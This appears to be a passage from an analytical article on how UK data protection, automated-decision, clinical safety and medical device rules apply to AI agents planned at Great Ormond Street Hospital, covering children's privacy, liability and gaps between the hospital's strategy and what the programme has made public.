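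Robinson reports that GOSH is "working closely" with the ICO but doesn't say how. GOSH could have a place in the Regulatory Sandbox, where ICO staff advise organisations on products still in development. In January, the ICO encouraged organisations building agents in the public interest to consider the Sandbox. GOSH could also have replied to the call for evidence or held a few meetings with the ICO. If an impact assessment finds a high risk that the hospital can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The ICO doesn't license AI systems, so other trusts shouldn't treat any of this contact as approval.

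### Decisions made without a person

The rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the old approach as a general ban with narrow exceptions and the new one as more permissive, with safeguards. An organisation that lets software make an important decision about someone must tell them about it, let them challenge it and provide a person to review it.

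This relaxation does little for hospitals, because stricter conditions apply to health data. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, an organisation can base such a decision on health data in only three situations:

- The person has given explicit consent, and the decision rests entirely on that consent.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is a substantial public interest.
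- The law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a substantial public interest.

NHS patients don't usually have a contract with their hospital. A trust's lawyers would have to judge whether its general legal powers are enough to authorise a particular automated decision, and I wouldn't build a booking system on the assumption that those powers are enough.

The restrictions apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO counts involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer understands the system's limits, considers the relevant information, has the authority to change the result, and completes the review before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

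Random sampling therefore won't make significant decisions about patients lawful, and neither will a member of staff who approves 200 requests without reading them.

All of this comes from draft guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the old guidance stays in place until the ICO finishes the new version, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November the ICO still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. GOSH may have to design its first patient-facing agents before the ICO publishes the final version.

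### Clinical safety and medical devices

Two NHS standards cover the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the one that puts it into use. Both are mandatory in England, and NHS England has been reviewing them. Since GOSH's own teams are helping to build the platform, the hospital may have duties under both.

Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and a log of hazards. One hazard might be that an agent misses "within six weeks" in a clinic letter and a child has a heart check too late. The team rates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and combines them into a risk score. It then adds a control, such as software that rejects any date after the six weeks, and scores the risk again. The safety officer reviews the case for going ahead, and the team keeps the log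 up to date while the system is in use.

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules on medical devices. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare that they comply and register the product, but riskier devices need an independent assessment. Software that appears to do only clerical work can also count as a device. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England advised that a product which uses generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably qualify.

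In GOSH's AI strategy, Taylor and Coker go further than the law by promising to classify all AI used in clinical settings as medical devices. Taken literally, that would include an agent that only finds free appointment slots. However, much of the British device regime has generally not applied to a hospital that makes a device solely for its own patients. If GOSH built a clinical agent under this exemption, another trust couldn't assume that the version Hyland sold was ready for use.

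These rules are likely to change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA set up, published its recommendations on 10 September. It had asked for evidence the previous winter, and 73 percent of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People content with the rules rarely answer a call for evidence, so the figure probably overstates dissatisfaction.

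The Commission recommended monitoring devices throughout their life, giving the public access to safety information and strengthening regulators' powers, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* describes another proposal, for staged authorisation, named after the plates on a learner driver's car. This would suit agents well because a hospital could show that an agent can safely flag test results before anyone let it order a test.

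Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Accepting them doesn't change the law, so for now a clinical agent at GOSH would have to meet the existing rules.

### Three tasks of rising risk

The rules depend on what an agent does, so the same platform could be lightly regulated in one department and heavily in another.

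| | Matching invoices | Rebooking a child's appointment | Acting on a test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Covers any people named | Applies, usually with health data | Applies, with health data |
| Automated-decision rules | Rarely apply | Apply if the change is significant and nobody reviews it | Apply unless a clinician decides |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Normally don't apply | Apply | Apply |
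| Medical device law | Doesn't apply | Applies if the agent judges who can safely wait | Very probably applies |
| Who should approve the system | Finance director, with data protection advice | Clinical safety officer and the service's managers | The same people, after the maker has met the device rules |
| Who should approve each action | Finance officer, for payments | Family or booking staff, and a clinician for a long delay | Clinician |
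| Who answers first for an error | The trust, to the company it owes | The trust, to the family | The trust, to the family |

Most suppliers are companies, so a decision about their invoices isn't a decision about a person. But some are individuals, such as self-employed speech therapists. If an agent wrongly withheld a therapist's fee and nobody reviewed the decision, the effect on the therapist's finances could be significant enough for the automated-decision rules to apply. GOSH can avoid this by having an officer make every decision to refuse payment.

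Rebooking is harder to classify. Moving a routine hearing test by two days matters little, but delaying an urgent heart scan by three months could matter a great deal. The ICO lists an effect on access to medical treatment as a sign that a decision is significant, and notes that a decision with little effect on most people can have a significant effect on a child. An organisation that can't reliably tell which cases are serious should apply the safeguards to every case.

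Suppose a clinic closes for repairs and an agent has to rebook 300 children. If staff spend two minutes reviewing each new date, the reviews take ten hours, which may be most of the time the agent saved. Checking one case in ten would take only an hour but leave 270 new dates unreviewed.

GOSH could avoid this by using fixed rules. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule that a person has set isn't making its own decision. A clinician could record the latest safe date for each child when requesting the appointment. The software would offer only slots before that date, the parent would choose one, and staff would handle the booking if no slots were left. Most rebookings would then probably fall outside the automated-decision rules, though GOSH's lawyers would need to confirm this.

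Such arrangements are much harder to use for test results. For example, doctors check the kidneys by measuring creatinine, a waste product. A level of 60 micromoles per litre is normal in an adult but roughly double what a doctor would expect in a toddler, so an agent that used the adult range would file a worrying result as normal. A clinician who saw the result could correct the mistake, but wouldn't see it if they reviewed only the results the agent had flagged.

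That difference also affects who is to blame. A doctor who approves a wrong dose without looking at the result may have to answer to an employer and a professional regulator, but it would be unfair to blame the doctor for a result the agent never showed. The trust would still owe the family an explanation and perhaps compensation, since it chose the system and has a duty of care to the child. It might recover some of the money from the software's maker, depending on the contract and the cause of the fault. GOSH's contract with Hyland isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the two would share the cost.

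NHS England warned trusts in its guidance on AI scribes that they could still be liable for claims arising from AI products, and there is little case law on how courts would divide liability. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients want clear accountability when something goes wrong. A hospital could at least name the person responsible for each agent before switching it on.

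Even a silent trial on test results raises the question of who must approve it. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees research in the NHS, has asked for greater clarity about when work on AI counts as research. A hospital can usually approve checks on its own service, but research needs outside approval. GOSH wants its findings to guide other trusts, which makes a clinical phase look more like research than an ordinary service check would.

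### Consent and children's data

"Consent" has two meanings here. One is consent to treatment, which is permission to examine or treat a patient. In England, 16- and 17-year-olds can normally give it themselves. Younger children can too if they understand enough about what the treatment involves, which is called Gillick competence after a 1985 court case. Otherwise, someone with parental responsibility decides.

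An NHS trust can usually rely on its public duties, rather than consent, to handle the information it needs for care, so it doesn't have to ask a parent's permission to store an appointment on a computer. Explicit consent is one legal condition under which a trust could let an agent make significant decisions from health data, but it would be a poor basis for a service. Consent has to be freely given, and parents who depend on the hospital may not feel free to refuse. They can also withdraw it at any time, so GOSH would have to keep a manual process for those who did.

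Privacy within a family can be a bigger problem than consent. If a 15-year-old has asked a clinic not to tell her parents about an appointment, an agent that rebooks it might text the new date to the only number on file, her mother's. An agent might also send a letter containing a child's new address to a father from whom a court is protecting the child. The appointment may be correct in both cases, but nobody can take the message back. The software should block such messages itself, because an agent might miss a warning in the notes.

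Children with rare diseases are also easy to identify, even without their names. England has roughly 560,000 births a year, so a disease that affects one baby in 100,000 would affect about 100 people under 18, if all survived. There are 18 × 2 × 9 = 324 combinations of age in years, sex and English region. If the children were spread evenly across these, about three-quarters would be the only child in their combination. An invoice for a drug that treats only that disease could therefore identify a patient to anyone who knew a little about the family, so removing names won't be enough to make the documents anonymous.

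The same small numbers make agents hard to test. If an agent correctly handled the results of all ten children with a disease, its true error rate for such children could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Taylor and Coker recognise that AI may perform worse for patients with rare conditions and propose diverse training data, regular bias audits and independent fairness reviews. But an audit can't find a pattern in ten cases, and rare conditions are a large part of GOSH's work. Until there is more evidence, it would be safer for an agent to pass these children's cases to staff.

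### The strategy's promises

The 2025 strategy contains several safeguards beyond the general commitment to human control. The partners have published little about how these safeguards apply to the agents.

| Commitment in the strategy | Public information about the programme |
|---|---|
| An ethics committee oversees all AI projects | Launch coverage doesn't mention a review |
| Clinicians have the final say | Manual processes continue during the test, but later approval rules aren't public |
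| The hospital documents how AI reached its decisions | Hyland's AI Control Tower will oversee and audit the agents |
| Patients can opt out, and families get plain explanations | Launch coverage doesn't describe any arrangements for families |
| Suppliers are open about how they use AI on GOSH's data | The partners have named the products but not the AI models |
| Identifiable patient data is never removed or transferred | The platform runs on AWS, and it is unclear whether it will hold patient data |

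Some of these gaps are unsurprising in a programme that starts with invoices. The ethics committee may also have reviewed the plans without a public announcement. But the strategy's wording covers all AI projects, so GOSH should be able to show that the committee has reviewed this one.

GOSH needs to explain its promise about patient data before any clinical phase. Taylor and Coker write that GOSH "will never permit the removal or transfer of identifiable patient data", yet they plan to use a cloud platform from Epic, which supplies the hospital's patient record system. They presumably mean that no company may take the data for its own purposes. A parent could reasonably read the sentence as a promise that the data stays inside the hospital, and might feel misled to learn that an agent was sending it to an AI model on Amazon's servers.

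The strategy also requires staff to record in a patient's notes what AI produced and how a person changed it. This is a stronger safeguard than a general audit trail because it shows whether the reviewer changed anything. GOSH could apply the same rule to invoices now.

GOSH could close most of the other gaps by publishing a summary of its impact assessment, the ethics committee's decision, and a list of what each agent can open and change. The government has a standard form for describing such systems, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies can use even where it isn't compulsory. The entry for the finance agents would be short, and families could read it before the hospital asked them to accept an agent that handles their child's appointments.
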